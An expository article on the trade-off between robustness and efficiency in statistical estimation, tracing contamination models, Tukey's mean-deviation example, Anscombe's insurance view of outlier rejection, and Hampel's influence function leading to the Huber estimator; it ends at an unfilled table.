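# The trade-off between robustness and efficiency in statistical estimation, from Box and Tukey to learning from contaminated data

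## Efficiency, contamination and the cost of robustness: the basic ideas

An estimator is a rule for estimating an unknown quantity from observations. For example, one can estimate a length by averaging ten readings of it. Statisticians want an estimator to be efficient, meaning that it comes close to the truth with few observations when the method's assumptions hold. They also want it to be robust, meaning that a few bad observations, or a modest error in the assumptions, do little harm. The two aims conflict. For normally distributed data, no unbiased estimator of the centre is more accurate than the arithmetic mean, yet one bad value can shift the mean by any amount. The median, which is the middle value of the ordered sample, barely changes when one value is badly wrong, but it is clearly less accurate than the mean on good normal data. Robust statistics, a field that took shape in the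 1960s, is largely the study of estimators that fall between these two.

A small real data set shows the problem. In 1905 Cushny and Peebles published measurements of how far two drugs prolonged sleep in ten subjects. The difference between the drugs was 1.3 hours for two of the subjects, and 0.0, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.8, 2.4 and 4.6 hours for the other eight. The statistician who wrote as "Student" used these differences in 1908 to illustrate the t-test, and many books then copied them as an example of a normal sample, according to R Documentation's *Cushny and Peebles Prolongation of Sleep Data*. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, tried a range of estimators on them. The mean is 1.58, and it falls to 1.24 without the 4.6. The median is 1.30. Trimmed means, which drop a fixed fraction of the sample at each end and average the rest, are close to the median. Now suppose a clerk misplaces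 a decimal point and enters 4.6 as 46, and then does the same with 2.4.

| Estimator | As published | 4.6 entered as 46 | 2.4 also entered as 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.58 | 5.72 | 7.88 |
| 10% trimmed mean | 1.40 | 1.40 | 4.10 |
| 20% trimmed mean | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Median | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 |

Trimming shortens the confidence interval even for the published values, which contain no clerical error. Hampel's 95% confidence interval from the mean runs from 0.70 to 2.46 hours, while the interval from the 20% trimmed mean runs from 0.87 to 1.79 hours, about half the length.

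Anyone who looked at the data would catch a 46, but automatic rules are less reliable because an extreme value also distorts the statistics used to detect it. Rousseeuw (2019), in *Robust Statistics*, gives the logarithms of ten incomes, nine of them between 9.52 and 10.47 and one at 15.21. A common rule flags any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. But the 15.21 raises the standard deviation from 0.27 to 1.68, so it lies only 2.8 standard deviations from the mean and is not flagged. If we instead measure distance from the median, in units of a scale based on the middle half of the data, the same value lies 31 units away.

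Bad values are also common. Hampel collected reports of 8–12% gross errors in a spot check of one clinic's medical data, and of 5% certain and 2% suspected errors in routine seismogram readings. He concluded that 5–10% of the values in a data set are usually wrong. These figures are half a century old, and they vary a great deal with the quality of the data.

### Measuring efficiency

If we drew many samples of the same size and computed an estimate from each, the estimates would scatter around their average. The bias of the estimator is that average minus the true value. Its variance measures how widely the estimates scatter, and its standard error is the square root of the variance. The mean squared error, a common summary of accuracy, equals the variance plus the square of the bias.

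How small can the variance be? The answer depends on how much one observation reveals about the unknown parameter θ. If the observations have density f(x; θ), the Fisher information is

I(θ) = E[(∂/∂θ log f(X; θ))²].

The Fisher information I(θ) is large when a small change in θ makes the observed values much more or much less probable. Under mild conditions, an unbiased estimator based on n independent observations has variance of at least 1/(n·I(θ)), which is called the Cramér–Rao bound.

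For a normal distribution with centre θ and standard deviation σ, the derivative inside the brackets is (x − θ)/σ². Its average square is σ²/σ⁴ = 1/σ², so the bound is σ²/n. The mean of n independent observations has this variance, so no unbiased estimator has a smaller variance on normal data.

The variance of the median can be approximated from the number of observations that fall below θ. Each observation does so with probability one half, so the count varies around n/2 with a standard deviation of √n/2. The median has to shift far enough from θ to make up the difference between the count and n/2. Near θ, a step of length d passes about n·f(θ)·d observations, where f(θ) is the height of the density at the centre. The typical shift is therefore (√n/2)/(n·f(θ)), or 1/(2f(θ)√n). For the normal distribution, f(θ) = 1/(σ√(2π)), and squaring the shift gives a variance of (π/2)σ²/n, about 1.57σ²/n.

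Relative efficiency is the variance of the best estimator divided by the variance of the one in use, on the same distribution. For the median on normal data it is 2/π, or about 64%. Because variance is proportional to 1/n, the median of 100 observations is about as accurate as the mean of 64, and a median needs about 157 observations to match the mean of 100. These are large-sample figures, and the loss is smaller in very small samples (with three observations the efficiency is about 74%).

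An efficiency percentage always refers to a particular distribution, and anyone who calls the median "inefficient" without naming one is assuming the normal. For the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and longer tails than the normal, the median is the maximum-likelihood estimator, and the mean is only 50% efficient in large samples.

### Contamination and heavy tails

Data are clean when every observation comes from the distribution F that the method assumes. The standard model of contaminated data comes from the Swiss statistician Peter Huber, whose *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (Huber, 1992, a reprint of a 1964 paper) studied normal data mixed with data from another distribution. In Huber contamination, each observation comes from the mixture (1 − ε)F + εH. It is drawn from F with probability 1 − ε and from H with probability ε, which is called the contamination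 proportion. The statistician assumes nothing about H.

Adversarial contamination is harsher than Huber contamination, in which an opponent can only add bad points and never sees the good ones. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) defines an adversarial opponent as one who inspects the whole clean sample, removes up to a fraction ε of it and replaces the removed points with arbitrary ones.

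An adversary can shift the median further than Huber contamination can. In a large normal sample with ε = 10%, Huber contamination that puts all the bad values far out on one side moves the median by 0.14σ. An adversary who moves the top tenth of the clean values to the far bottom shifts it by 0.25σ. The extra harm here comes from removing good observations. An opponent who could remove the same share of the upper tail without seeing the sample would do just as much damage.

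For other tasks, an adversary who can see the data does have an advantage. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that collecting a larger sample and running the original algorithm on a random part of it nearly cancels that advantage. Under their guarantee, however, the larger sample can grow as the fourth power of the original size, and they show that a polynomial increase is unavoidable for some tasks. The two adversaries are therefore not equivalent for a statistician who worries about wasting 5% of the data.

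Heavy tails are a separate problem from contamination. Every observation is genuine, but the distribution produces extreme values much more often than a normal distribution does. Mildly heavy tails are common. Harold Jeffreys studied nine long series of careful measurements and described the errors by t-distributions with about 5 to 9 degrees of freedom, which look normal in the middle but have fatter tails. According to Hampel, the mean is between 80% and 93% efficient for those distributions. Recent work such as *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) treats heavy tails and contamination as distinct problems that can occur in the same data.

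What one should estimate depends on whether extreme observations come from contamination or heavy tails. Under contamination, the target is the centre of F, and the bad points carry no information about it, whereas the extremes of a heavy-tailed distribution are part of it and contribute to its mean. In Hampel's example, someone who wants the average income of a population cannot discard the rich, and a method that describes the bulk of the data estimates a different quantity. The mean, median and trimmed mean are easiest to compare for symmetric distributions, where all three estimate the same number.

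For a heavy-tailed distribution with finite variance, the error of the mean still shrinks to zero as the sample grows, but under contamination no estimator can guarantee this. Diakonikolas and Kane explain why with two normal distributions whose centres differ by an amount proportional to ε. An opponent can choose noise N₁ for one and N₂ for the other so that the two contaminated mixtures are identical. Even with an infinite sample, we would then learn only the mixture and could not tell which centre is the true one.

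The total error therefore falls with n at first, much as on clean data, and then levels off. de Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, describe these two regimes and note that the level depends on the contamination proportion and on what one can assume about the clean distribution. In the example with 10% Huber contamination on one side, the median has a standard error of about 0.14σ at 100 observations, the same size as its bias. A more efficient estimator with the same bias would noticeably reduce the total error well below that sample size, but would make little difference well above it, where the bias dominates.

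### Breakdown point and the two losses

The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of bad data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean it is 1/n, which tends to zero as the sample grows, because one bad observation is enough. For the median it tends to 50%. No location estimator that shifts along with the data can do better, since the good part of the sample can't be identified when more than half of it is bad. For a trimmed mean, the breakdown point equals the trimming fraction. In the table of sleep data, which has ten observations, the 10% trimmed mean drops one value at each end, so one misplaced decimal point can't push it arbitrarily far, but two can.

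The breakdown point is a crude measure because it gives only the amount of contamination that makes an estimate worthless, not the damage that smaller amounts do. The influence function covers the opposite extreme, giving the effect of adding a very small amount of data at a chosen value.

The next table gives each estimator's breakdown point and its large-sample variance in units of σ²/n. It lists the variance for clean normal data and for data in which one observation in a hundred comes from a normal distribution with the same centre and five times the standard deviation.

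| Estimator | Variance, clean data | Relative efficiency, clean data | Variance, 1% contamination | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 100% | 1.24 | 0 |
| 10% trimmed mean | 1.06 | 94% | 1.09 | 10% |
| 20% trimmed mean | 1.14 | 87% | 1.17 | 20% |
| Median | 1.57 | 64% | 1.60 | 50% |

On clean data, the 10% trimmed mean has a variance 6% higher than the mean's, and the median's is 57% higher. Under the 1% contamination here, the mean's variance rises by 24%, because 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 25 = 1.24, while the variances of the other three estimators hardly change. Both trimmed means then have a lower variance than the mean, but the median overtakes the mean only when the contamination reaches about 2.7%. (John Tukey had made the same kind of comparison in 1960, with a milder contaminating distribution.) This contamination is symmetric, so it adds variance but no bias. If the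 same 1% of bad values all lay 20σ to one side, they would also shift the mean by 0.2σ.

Trimming 1% of the observations from each end of a sample loses almost no efficiency on clean data, but the resulting mean can break down once more than 1% of the observations are grossly wrong in the same direction. Trimmed means therefore only partly support Hampel's optimistic claim that an arbitrarily small loss in efficiency can bring a tremendous gain in robustness. Huber later set three requirements for a good method, listed on the web page *Robust statistics*: near-optimal efficiency at the assumed model, only slight harm from small deviations, and no catastrophe from somewhat larger ones. A lightly trimmed mean meets the first two but may fail the third.

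### Two meanings of "efficient"

In statistics, efficiency refers to how much of the information in the data an estimator uses. In computer science, an efficient algorithm is one with a manageable running time, usually polynomial in the size of the problem. Recent papers on robust learning use the word in both senses, sometimes with a qualifier. For example, *LARP* (2025) uses "sample efficiency" for the statistical sense. Reserving "efficiency" for the statistical sense and using "running time" for the computational one helps avoid confusion.

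An estimator can make efficient use of data but be hard to compute. The Tukey median extends the median to data with many dimensions, and Diakonikolas and Kane call it sample-efficient for normal data. But it is NP-hard to compute in general, which makes it impractical beyond a few dimensions.

Computational limits can determine whether one kind of contamination is harder to handle than another. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares opponents who corrupt a random subset of the training examples with opponents who choose which examples to corrupt. Given unlimited running time, a brute-force search can handle either, with an error proportional to the noise rate. For polynomial-time algorithms, under a standard cryptographic assumption, there are learning problems with a known data distribution where the tolerable noise rates for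 the two kinds of opponent differ by an arbitrarily large factor.

Much of the recent theory also differs in stating errors only up to an unspecified constant factor. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, gives the error of the median on adversarially contaminated normal data as at most a constant times (1/√n + ε). He calls the ε term the cost of contamination and shows that no estimator can improve on this rate. By that standard, the median "completely resolves" the one-dimensional problem. The median wastes 36% of the data when they are clean, but this loss affects only the constant, which is what relative efficiency measures.

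## How Box, Tukey and Anscombe posed the problem

The astronomer Arthur Eddington and the statistician Ronald Fisher disagreed about how to measure spread. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, and the mean deviation is the average absolute distance. Eddington recommended the mean deviation in a 1914 book on the movements of the stars. Fisher answered in 1920 that for normal data it is less efficient than the standard deviation by a constant factor. It is only 88% as efficient, so anyone who uses it in effect discards about one observation in eight.

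Fisher's calculation is correct, but it holds only for exactly normal data. It nevertheless seemed to end the debate, according to Kafadar (2003) in *John Tukey and Robustness*. Huber (2009), in *On the Non-Optimality of Optimal Procedures*, argues that Fisher's mistake was to treat the normal model as the exact truth. Between 1948 and 1960, George Box worked out the consequences for tests, John Tukey for estimators and Francis Anscombe for the rejection of outliers.

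### Box on tests that fail

Box came to the problem through industrial testing. In 1947, while still a student, he took a summer job at Imperial Chemical Industries near Manchester, in a laboratory that flexed pieces of rubber and plastic until they broke. The usual statistical analyses assumed normal and independent errors. Box (1981) recalled doubting both assumptions in *This Week's Citation Classic*. A piece breaks at its weakest point, so breaking strength should follow an extreme value distribution, and plots of past data confirmed that it was not normal.

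Box's 1953 paper, *Non-normality and tests on variances*, compared tests of whether several groups have the same mean with tests of whether they have the same variance. Non-normal data did much less harm to the tests on means, because in large samples the variance of a sample mean is σ²/n whatever the shape of the distribution, whereas the variance of a sample variance is (κ − 1)σ⁴/n. The kurtosis, κ, is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by σ⁴. It is 3 for a normal distribution and larger for most long-tailed ones.

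A standard test on variances assumes that the kurtosis κ is 3. If the true value is larger, sample variances differ between groups by more than the test allows for, and the test too often finds differences that do not exist. Collecting more data does not help, because the real and assumed variation shrink at the same rate.

Suppose 1% of the observations come from a normal distribution with three times the standard deviation of the rest. The kurtosis is then 4.63. In large samples, a test comparing two variances gives a false alarm about 15% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Bartlett's test, which can compare any number of variances at once, gives a false alarm about 41% of the time with ten groups.

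Statisticians often ran Bartlett's test to check that the variances were equal before they compared the means. Box objected that this preliminary test was far less robust than the comparison it was meant to protect, and likened running it to sending out a rowing boat to see whether the water was calm enough for an ocean liner.

In the paper's conclusion, which Kafadar quotes, Box called robustness "even more important in practice" than maximum power or full efficiency. (The power of a test is its probability of detecting a real difference.) He wrote that statisticians should sacrifice power and efficiency when they conflict with robustness. The journal's referee opposed publication, but the editor, Egon Pearson, published the paper anyway.

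Box added a footnote saying that a 1948 paper by Tukey, which he had only just come across, expressed similar views. Tukey had asked for a version of the t-test that would be less sensitive to skewed data. The t-test divides the distance between the sample mean and a hypothesised value by the estimated standard error, and skewness distorts it when testing for a difference in one direction only. Tukey expected the modified test to lose a little power on symmetric data, because "there is always a quid pro quo in statistics", except where the original method is inefficient. A method that is both more accurate and more robust can sometimes replace an inefficient one, but replacing a method that is already fully efficient under the assumed model can only reduce accuracy under that model.

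### Tukey's contaminated normal distribution

Tukey credited Charles Winsor, a colleague at Princeton, with teaching him to beware of extreme values and especially of giving them high weight. The standard deviation gives them high weight because it squares every distance. When Tukey raised the point with other statisticians, they disagreed sharply, and he began sampling from contaminated distributions to supply some facts. He published the results in his 1960 paper *A survey of sampling from contaminated distributions*.

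Tukey presented the main result as a puzzle. He considered a normal population mixed with small amounts of another that has the same mean but three times the standard deviation. With no contamination, the mean deviation is 88% as efficient as the standard deviation. Tukey asked whether this figure rises, falls or stays the same as the contamination increases, and told readers to think long and carefully before turning over two pages for the answer.

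Let X come from (1 − ε)N(0, 1) + εN(0, 9), where N(0, 9) is the normal distribution with variance 9. Each moment of the mixture is a weighted average of the moments of its two parts:

E(X²) = 1 + 8ε,

E(X⁴) = 3(1 + 80ε),

E|X| = √(2/π)·(1 + 2ε).

The standard deviation and the mean deviation estimate different multiples of the same scale, so a fair comparison divides each variance by the square of the quantity estimated. The average of the squares has variance [E(X⁴) − E(X²)²]/n. Taking the square root halves the relative error and so divides the relative variance by four. The relative variance of the standard deviation is therefore

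[3(1 + 80ε)/(1 + 8ε)² − 1]/(4n).

The mean deviation is an average of absolute values, with variance [E(X²) − (E|X|)²]/n. Its relative variance is

[π(1 + 8ε)/(2(1 + 2ε)²) − 1]/n.

Dividing the first expression by the second gives the efficiency of the mean deviation relative to the standard deviation. For clean data this is 0.500/0.571, or 0.876, which is Fisher's 88%. At ε = 0.002 it is 0.593/0.583, or 1.016, so two contaminated observations in a thousand are enough to reverse the ranking.

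| Contamination proportion ε | Efficiency of the mean deviation relative to the standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.002 | 1.02 |
| 0.01 | 1.44 |
| 0.05 | 2.03 |
| 0.10 | 1.90 |

The two measures are equally efficient at about ε = 0.0018. Tukey's paper gave this value as 0.018, ten times too high, and Huber later corrected it. The error made Tukey's case look weaker than it was, since at 0.018 the mean deviation is already 70% more efficient. It remains more efficient until about half of the observations come from the wider distribution.

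The reversal occurs because the accuracy of the standard deviation depends on the average fourth power, which also causes Box's tests on variances to fail. At ε = 0.002, the wider distribution supplies only 0.6% of the average absolute value and 1.8% of the average square, but 14% of the average fourth power.

Nobody could detect this amount of contamination by looking at the data. In a normal sample of 1,000 observations, we expect 2.7 to lie more than three standard deviations from the centre. If two of the 1,000 come from the wider distribution, we expect 3.3. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, regards this as Tukey's decisive insight. An analyst will notice large departures from normality and deal with them, so the practical danger comes from departures too small to notice.

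The standard deviation and the mean deviation are equally efficient at the crossing point, so a statistician with 0.2% contamination loses almost nothing by using either. The larger losses come at 1% and above, which is the realistic range, since Huber puts the usual rate of gross errors between 1% and 10%. The mean deviation is not robust either, because one sufficiently bad value can make it arbitrarily large. Tukey's example shows how fragile the standard deviation is, but there are better replacements for it than the mean deviation.

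The arithmetic mean loses efficiency too, though less. In the same mixture its variance is (1 + 8ε)/n, or 1.80/n at ε = 0.1. Hampel gives its efficiency there as about 70%, and reports that the efficiency of a mean with 6% trimmed from each end stays above about 95% from 0 to 10% contamination. The trimmed mean has a variance of 1.03/n on clean data and 1.31/n at 10% contamination, and its variance is lower than the mean's once contamination passes about 0.6%. At 10% contamination the mean and the median both have a variance of 1.80/n, although Hampel ranks the mean below the median there.

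Estimates of spread are thus much more sensitive than estimates of centre. This also holds for the t-distributions that Jeffreys fitted to careful measurements, for which Hampel puts the efficiency of the standard deviation between 40% and 83%, in each case lower than that of the mean.

### Validity and efficiency

Box's work on tests and Tukey's on estimators concern different kinds of failure. A method has robustness of validity if its stated error rate remains correct when the assumptions are somewhat wrong, so that a 95% confidence interval, for example, still contains the true value about 95% of the time. It has robustness of efficiency if it also stays close to the accuracy of the best available method.

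A procedure can remain valid without remaining efficient. In 1955 Box and Andersen found that, with long-tailed data, the standard tests on means reject a true hypothesis slightly less often than they should. The tests reject too often with short-tailed data, but Tukey observed that long tails seem to be more common in practice. Anyone who cared only about validity could therefore keep using the t-test with symmetric data.

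Inefficiency lowers power and widens confidence intervals. The mean's long confidence interval for the sleep data, for example, may be valid, but it makes poor use of ten observations. Under Tukey's 10% contamination, an investigator who uses the mean needs about 43% more observations than one who uses the best estimator for that mixture, and a check of error rates would not reveal this inefficiency.

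Tukey argued in 1960 that robustness of efficiency is at least as important as robustness of significance levels. Box had been willing to give up efficiency for the sake of valid conclusions. Tukey instead compared variances, giving up a little accuracy on normal data to gain accuracy on nearly normal data. To judge whether this trade is a good one, a statistician needs to measure both the loss and the gain.

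### Anscombe's insurance policy

Anscombe (1960), in *Rejection of Outliers*, supplied those measures while studying when to discard a reading that lies far from the others, a question astronomers and surveyors had argued about since the nineteenth century. Friedrich Bessel wrote in 1838 that he had never rejected an observation merely because of its large residual. Benjamin Peirce published the first rejection rule based on probability in 1852, and William Chauvenet published a simpler one in 1863. Thomas Wright's 1884 rule was to reject any value whose residual exceeded 3.37 standard deviations.

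Anscombe complained that the designers of such rules had all treated them as something like significance tests. Most modern rules gave each data set a 5% chance of losing a good observation, and nobody had explained why 5% was the right figure. A chemist who applies a rejection rule to routine analyses already believes that bad readings occur, and wants to limit the damage rather than test whether they exist.

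A rejection rule is therefore like a householder's fire insurance, and a buyer should ask what the premium is, how much protection the policy gives, and how great the danger of fire is. Anscombe defined the terms as follows:

- The premium is the percentage increase in the variance of the estimate that results from using the rule when every observation comes from the same normal distribution.
- The protection is the reduction in variance, or in mean squared error, that the rule brings when bad readings are present.

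An estimator with a premium of p has relative efficiency 1/(1 + p), so the median's 64% efficiency on normal data corresponds to a premium of 57%. The 6% trimmed mean has a premium of about 3%. Under Tukey's 10% contamination, its variance is 1.31/n, compared with 1.80/n for the sample mean, a protection of 27%.

Anscombe's Rule 1 is meant for small sets of repeated measurements, such as the three or four determinations common in chemical analysis. It assumes that long experience with the method has already established the standard deviation σ. The steps are:

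1. Average all the readings and find the one furthest from the average.
2. If its distance from the average exceeds Cσ, for a chosen number C, discard it and average the rest.
3. Otherwise, keep the average of all the readings.

The rule discards at most one reading. Discarding every reading beyond the limit would be dangerous, because a single wild value can shift the average so far that all the readings lie beyond the limit.

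Suppose that σ = 1, C = 2.66 and the readings are 10.0, 10.4 and 15.0. The average is 11.8, and the third reading is 3.2 away from it, so the rule discards that reading and gives 10.2, the average of the other two. The rule would have kept a third reading of 13.0, which is only 1.87 from the new average of 11.13, even though it is 2.6 above the next highest reading.

To find the premium for three readings, let z be the distance between the average and the reading furthest from it. Discarding that reading moves the estimate by z/2. When the data are clean and normal, the average is independent of the readings' distances from it, so this movement only adds noise. The premium is three times the expected value of (z/2)²/σ², with that quantity counted as zero when the rule discards nothing.

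With C = 2.66, Anscombe calculated that the rule discards 0.107% of good readings, or one reading from about one sample in 313. In those samples the estimate moves by about 1.44σ. Multiplying 1.44² by three and dividing by 313 gives a premium of about 2%. Raising C to 2.85 lowers the premium to 1%, and at 3.02 it is 0.5%.

For large samples, Anscombe's approximate formulas give a 1% premium at C = 3.37, which is Wright's limit. Wright had argued that the rule does little damage because it rejects only about one good observation in a thousand, and he was right if damage is measured by the premium.

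Anscombe's paper deferred the exact protection figures for three readings. Guttman and Smith (1969) calculated them in *Investigation of Rules for Dealing With Outliers in Small Samples* for the case where one reading contains an error of known size. The last column of the table gives the protection we would get if we knew which reading was bad and always discarded it.

| Error in one of three readings | Protection, 1% premium | Protection, 5% premium | Bad reading always discarded |
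|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | −5% | −12.5% | 36% |
| 4σ | 24% | 36% | 76% |
| 6σ | 79% | 83% | 88% |
| 10σ | 96% | 96% | 96% |

The rule does as well as perfect knowledge would against an error of 10σ, and a higher premium doesn't improve the result. With an error of 4σ, it achieves less than a third of what is possible at the 1% premium, and a higher premium helps. An error of 2σ shifts the average by only 0.67σ, but with C = 2.85 the rule moves the estimate by at least 1.42σ whenever it acts, so it tends to overcorrect and make the estimate worse.

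Premium and protection are percentages of different amounts, so we cannot compare them directly. On clean data the variance of the average is 0.33σ², and a 1% premium adds 0.0033σ². With an error of 6σ in one reading, the mean squared error without the rule is 4.33σ², and a protection of 79% reduces this by 3.44σ². The rule therefore lowers the mean squared error overall if more than about one sample in a thousand contains an error of that size. For errors of 4σ the threshold is about one sample in 150. Both frequencies are far below the 5–10% of wrong values that Hampel considered usual. This supports Anscombe's remark that the householder need not study the danger of fire closely when the premium is moderate and the protection good.

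Guttman and Smith also tried two milder treatments than rejection. Winsor's device replaces the suspect reading with its nearest neighbour, and a third rule moves the reading only as far as the limit. At a 1% premium and an error of 4σ, rejection gives 24% protection, Winsor's device 30% and the third rule 34%. At 10σ the third rule gives only 74%, because it never completely removes a bad reading's influence. The choice between the rules therefore depends on how large one expects the errors to be.

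Protection also becomes harder as the analyst estimates more effects from the same observations, because the fitted values follow a bad reading more closely and leave a smaller residual. In Anscombe's approximate calculations for a 2% premium, an error of about 5σ is large enough for the rule to work well when the analyst estimates a single mean from a large sample. If the analyst fits so many effects that the residual degrees of freedom are only a fifth of the number of observations, the error must be nearly 13σ.

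All of this assumes that σ is known. If we estimate it from the same three readings, a bad reading inflates the estimate and so escapes detection, as the extreme income did in Rousseeuw's example. Anscombe found that, to keep the premium at 2%, one could discard an extreme reading only if it lay more than 82 times as far from the middle reading as the other extreme did. This rule would have about an even chance of discarding a reading with an error of 79σ. Anscombe called it "utterly useless and absurd", and suspected that such rules would have little power whenever the estimate of σ had fewer than about 30 degrees of freedom. Insurance for the mean therefore requires a reliable measure of spread, and Tukey's example shows how easily the usual one goes wrong.

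### A robust procedure or a robust model

Anscombe and Tukey kept the normal distribution as a reference point and changed how they treated the data. Box came to prefer changing the assumed distribution. According to Huber, Box told Tukey, half in jest, at a 1978 workshop on robustness organised by the US Army Research Office that he had invented the term and could define it as he pleased. Box thought robustness should come from choosing a proper model, not from tampering with the data by trimming or Winsorizing them, but he did not explain how to choose the model.

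In simple cases one can translate between the two approaches. If the errors have density f, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the centre θ solves

Σ f′(xᵢ − θ)/f(xᵢ − θ) = 0.

For a normal density, the ratio f′/f is proportional to the distance from θ, and the solution is the mean. For a Laplace density, the ratio depends only on which side of θ the observation is on, and the solution is the median. For a t-distribution, the ratio first grows with distance and then declines, so distant observations have less effect. Someone who follows Box and assumes a long-tailed model therefore discounts outliers, much as Tukey did directly.

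Modelling the errors explicitly does not avoid the loss of efficiency. A statistician who assumes Laplace errors and computes the median loses as much efficiency when the errors are normal as one who chose the median for its robustness. The advantage of the model is that it makes the assumption about the errors explicit, so that others can criticise it and a Bayesian can combine it with prior knowledge, as Box did.

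Some procedures, however, have no corresponding model. A procedure that ignores every observation beyond some distance would need a density f for which f′/f is zero there. The density would then be constant out to infinity, which is impossible for a probability distribution. Tukey could therefore use a rule that rejects distant values outright, but a strict follower of Box could not.

Huber thinks the Bayesian approach has a built-in weakness, because it computes the best answer for the chosen model as though the model were exactly true. Adding a parameter for longer tails does not guarantee robustness, and Huber sees no reliable guidelines for choosing such extensions. He proposes choosing the least informative of the models one considers plausible, which in simple problems leads to nearly the same procedure as the non-Bayesian theory he began in 1964. Huber is not neutral, since he worked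 with Tukey on the Princeton robustness study of 1970–71, but he also calls it a chicken-and-egg question whether the robust procedure or the unfavourable model comes first.

At the workshop organiser's request, Tukey wrote a short note on his position that night. As Huber summarises it, users can treat all efficiencies between 90% and 100% as nearly the same, but those who design methods should still care about another half a percent. Tukey advised people to routinely run both classical and robust methods, and to think hard when the answers differ by enough to matter.

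## Why limiting the influence of outliers costs accuracy on clean data

Anscombe calculated the accuracy lost on clean data for one rejection rule at a time. In his doctoral thesis of the late 1960s, Frank Hampel introduced the influence function, which can be used to calculate this loss for almost any estimator and to explain why there has to be one. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) treats the function as essentially the first derivative of an estimator.

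### The influence function

Let T(F) be the value that an estimator would give for an unlimited sample from the distribution F. Now replace a small fraction t of F with observations that all equal x. The influence function is the rate at which the estimate changes:

IF(x) = lim (t→0) [T((1 − t)F + tδₓ) − T(F)]/t,

where δₓ is the distribution with all its probability at x. In a large sample of n observations, one more observation at x moves the estimate by about IF(x)/n.

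Moving a fraction t of a distribution to the point x changes its mean from μ to (1 − t)μ + tx, so the influence function of the mean is x − μ, which is unbounded. The influence function of the median is 1/(2f(θ)) above the centre θ and −1/(2f(θ)) below it, where f is the density. On normal data these values are ±1.25σ. If we add an observation 10σ above the centre to a sample of 100, the mean moves by about 0.1σ and the median by about 0.0125σ. The median would move just as far if the observation were only 2σ above the centre. The influence function of the variance is (x − μ)² − σ², which grows with the square of the distance, so outliers do much more harm to the usual estimates of spread than to the mean.

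The gross-error sensitivity is the largest absolute value of the influence function. It is infinite for the mean and 1.25σ for the median. To a first approximation, contaminating a proportion ε of the data shifts an estimate by at most ε times the sensitivity, as Nagy (2025) shows in *Robust Statistical Methods*. For the median with 10% contamination, this bound is 0.125σ, while the exact maximum shift is 0.14σ.

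The influence function also determines the variance. In a large sample, each observation contributes its own small shift, and the error of the estimate is approximately the average of these shifts:

T(Fₙ) − T(F) ≈ (1/n)·Σ IF(xᵢ),

where Fₙ is the distribution of the sample itself. The influence function averages to zero over F, so the variance of the estimate is approximately E[IF(X)²]/n. For the mean, the average square is σ². For the median it is 1/(4f(θ)²), or 1.57σ² on normal data, which agrees with the earlier calculation from counts.

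The maximum of the influence function measures how much harm a bad observation can do, and the average of its square measures the estimator's accuracy on clean data.

### Why a cap raises the variance

An estimator of θ has to follow θ. If the true value increases by a small amount δ, the estimate should increase by δ too. The change in θ alters the density at x by δ·s(x)·f(x), where

s(x) = ∂/∂θ log f(x; θ)

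is the score, whose average square is the Fisher information I(θ). The influence function converts each small change in the density into a change in the estimate, so the total change is δ·E[IF(X)·s(X)]. This must equal δ, which gives the condition

E[IF(X)·s(X)] = 1.

The function s(x)/I(θ) satisfies it. Any other influence function that does so can be written as s(x)/I(θ) + r(x), where r is the gap between the two. The condition then requires E[r(X)·s(X)] = 0. When we square the influence function and take the average, the cross term disappears:

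E[IF(X)²] = 1/I(θ) + E[r(X)²].

The first term is the Cramér–Rao bound for a single observation. An estimator reaches the bound only if r is zero, so that its influence function is proportional to the score. Otherwise its extra variance is the average squared gap between its influence function and the efficient one. (The argument assumes that the estimate varies smoothly with the distribution.)

For normal data with σ = 1 and θ = 0, the score is x and the Fisher information is 1, so the efficient influence function is the straight line x. The median's influence function is 1.253·sign(x), which differs from the efficient one by 1.253·sign(x) − x. The average square of this difference is 0.57, so the median's large-sample variance is 57% higher than the efficient estimator's.

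The mean's influence function is an unbounded straight line, so an estimator that caps influence must depart from that line somewhere, which raises its variance on normal data. In a clean sample, a value 2.5σ from the centre is genuine, and the mean uses that full distance. A robust estimator discounts part of it because a gross error could have produced the same value.

### Hampel's problem and the Huber estimator

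In his thesis, Hampel found the estimator with the smallest variance on clean data among those whose sensitivity does not exceed some number c. The lecture notes *Optimally Bounding the GES (Hampel's Problem)* give a short proof for M-estimators of the centre of normal data with σ = 1.

An M-estimator solves Σψ(xᵢ − θ) = 0 for a chosen function ψ, and its influence function is proportional to ψ. Multiplying ψ by a constant does not change the estimate, so we can scale it to make E[ψ(X)·X] = 1. Then ψ is itself the influence function, and the proof has three steps:

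1. For any number β, E[(ψ(X) − βX)²] = E[ψ(X)²] − 2β + β². The last two terms do not depend on ψ, so the ψ with the smallest variance is the one closest to the line βx in average squared distance.
2. If |ψ| may not exceed c, the closest function follows the line until it reaches c and stays flat from there on.
3. Let k be the point where the line reaches the cap. The scaling condition then requires a slope of β = 1/(2Φ(k) − 1), where Φ(k) is the probability that a standard normal value is below k.

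Apart from the constant factor β, the solution is Huber's ψ:

ψ(x) = x for |x| ≤ k, and ψ(x) = k·sign(x) for |x| > k.

The M-estimator with this ψ is the Huber estimator, and k is its tuning constant. The estimator approaches the mean as k grows and the median as k shrinks to zero. The slope β is always greater than 1. At k = 1.345 it is 1.22, so observations near the centre have 22% more influence on the Huber estimator than on the mean, which makes up for the influence that extreme observations lose.

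With φ for the standard normal density, the efficiency and sensitivity of the Huber estimator on clean normal data are

efficiency = (2Φ(k) − 1)² / [2Φ(k) − 1 − 2kφ(k) + 2k²(1 − Φ(k))],

sensitivity = k/(2Φ(k) − 1), in units of σ.

| k | Clean observations beyond ±k | Relative efficiency | Premium | Sensitivity (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
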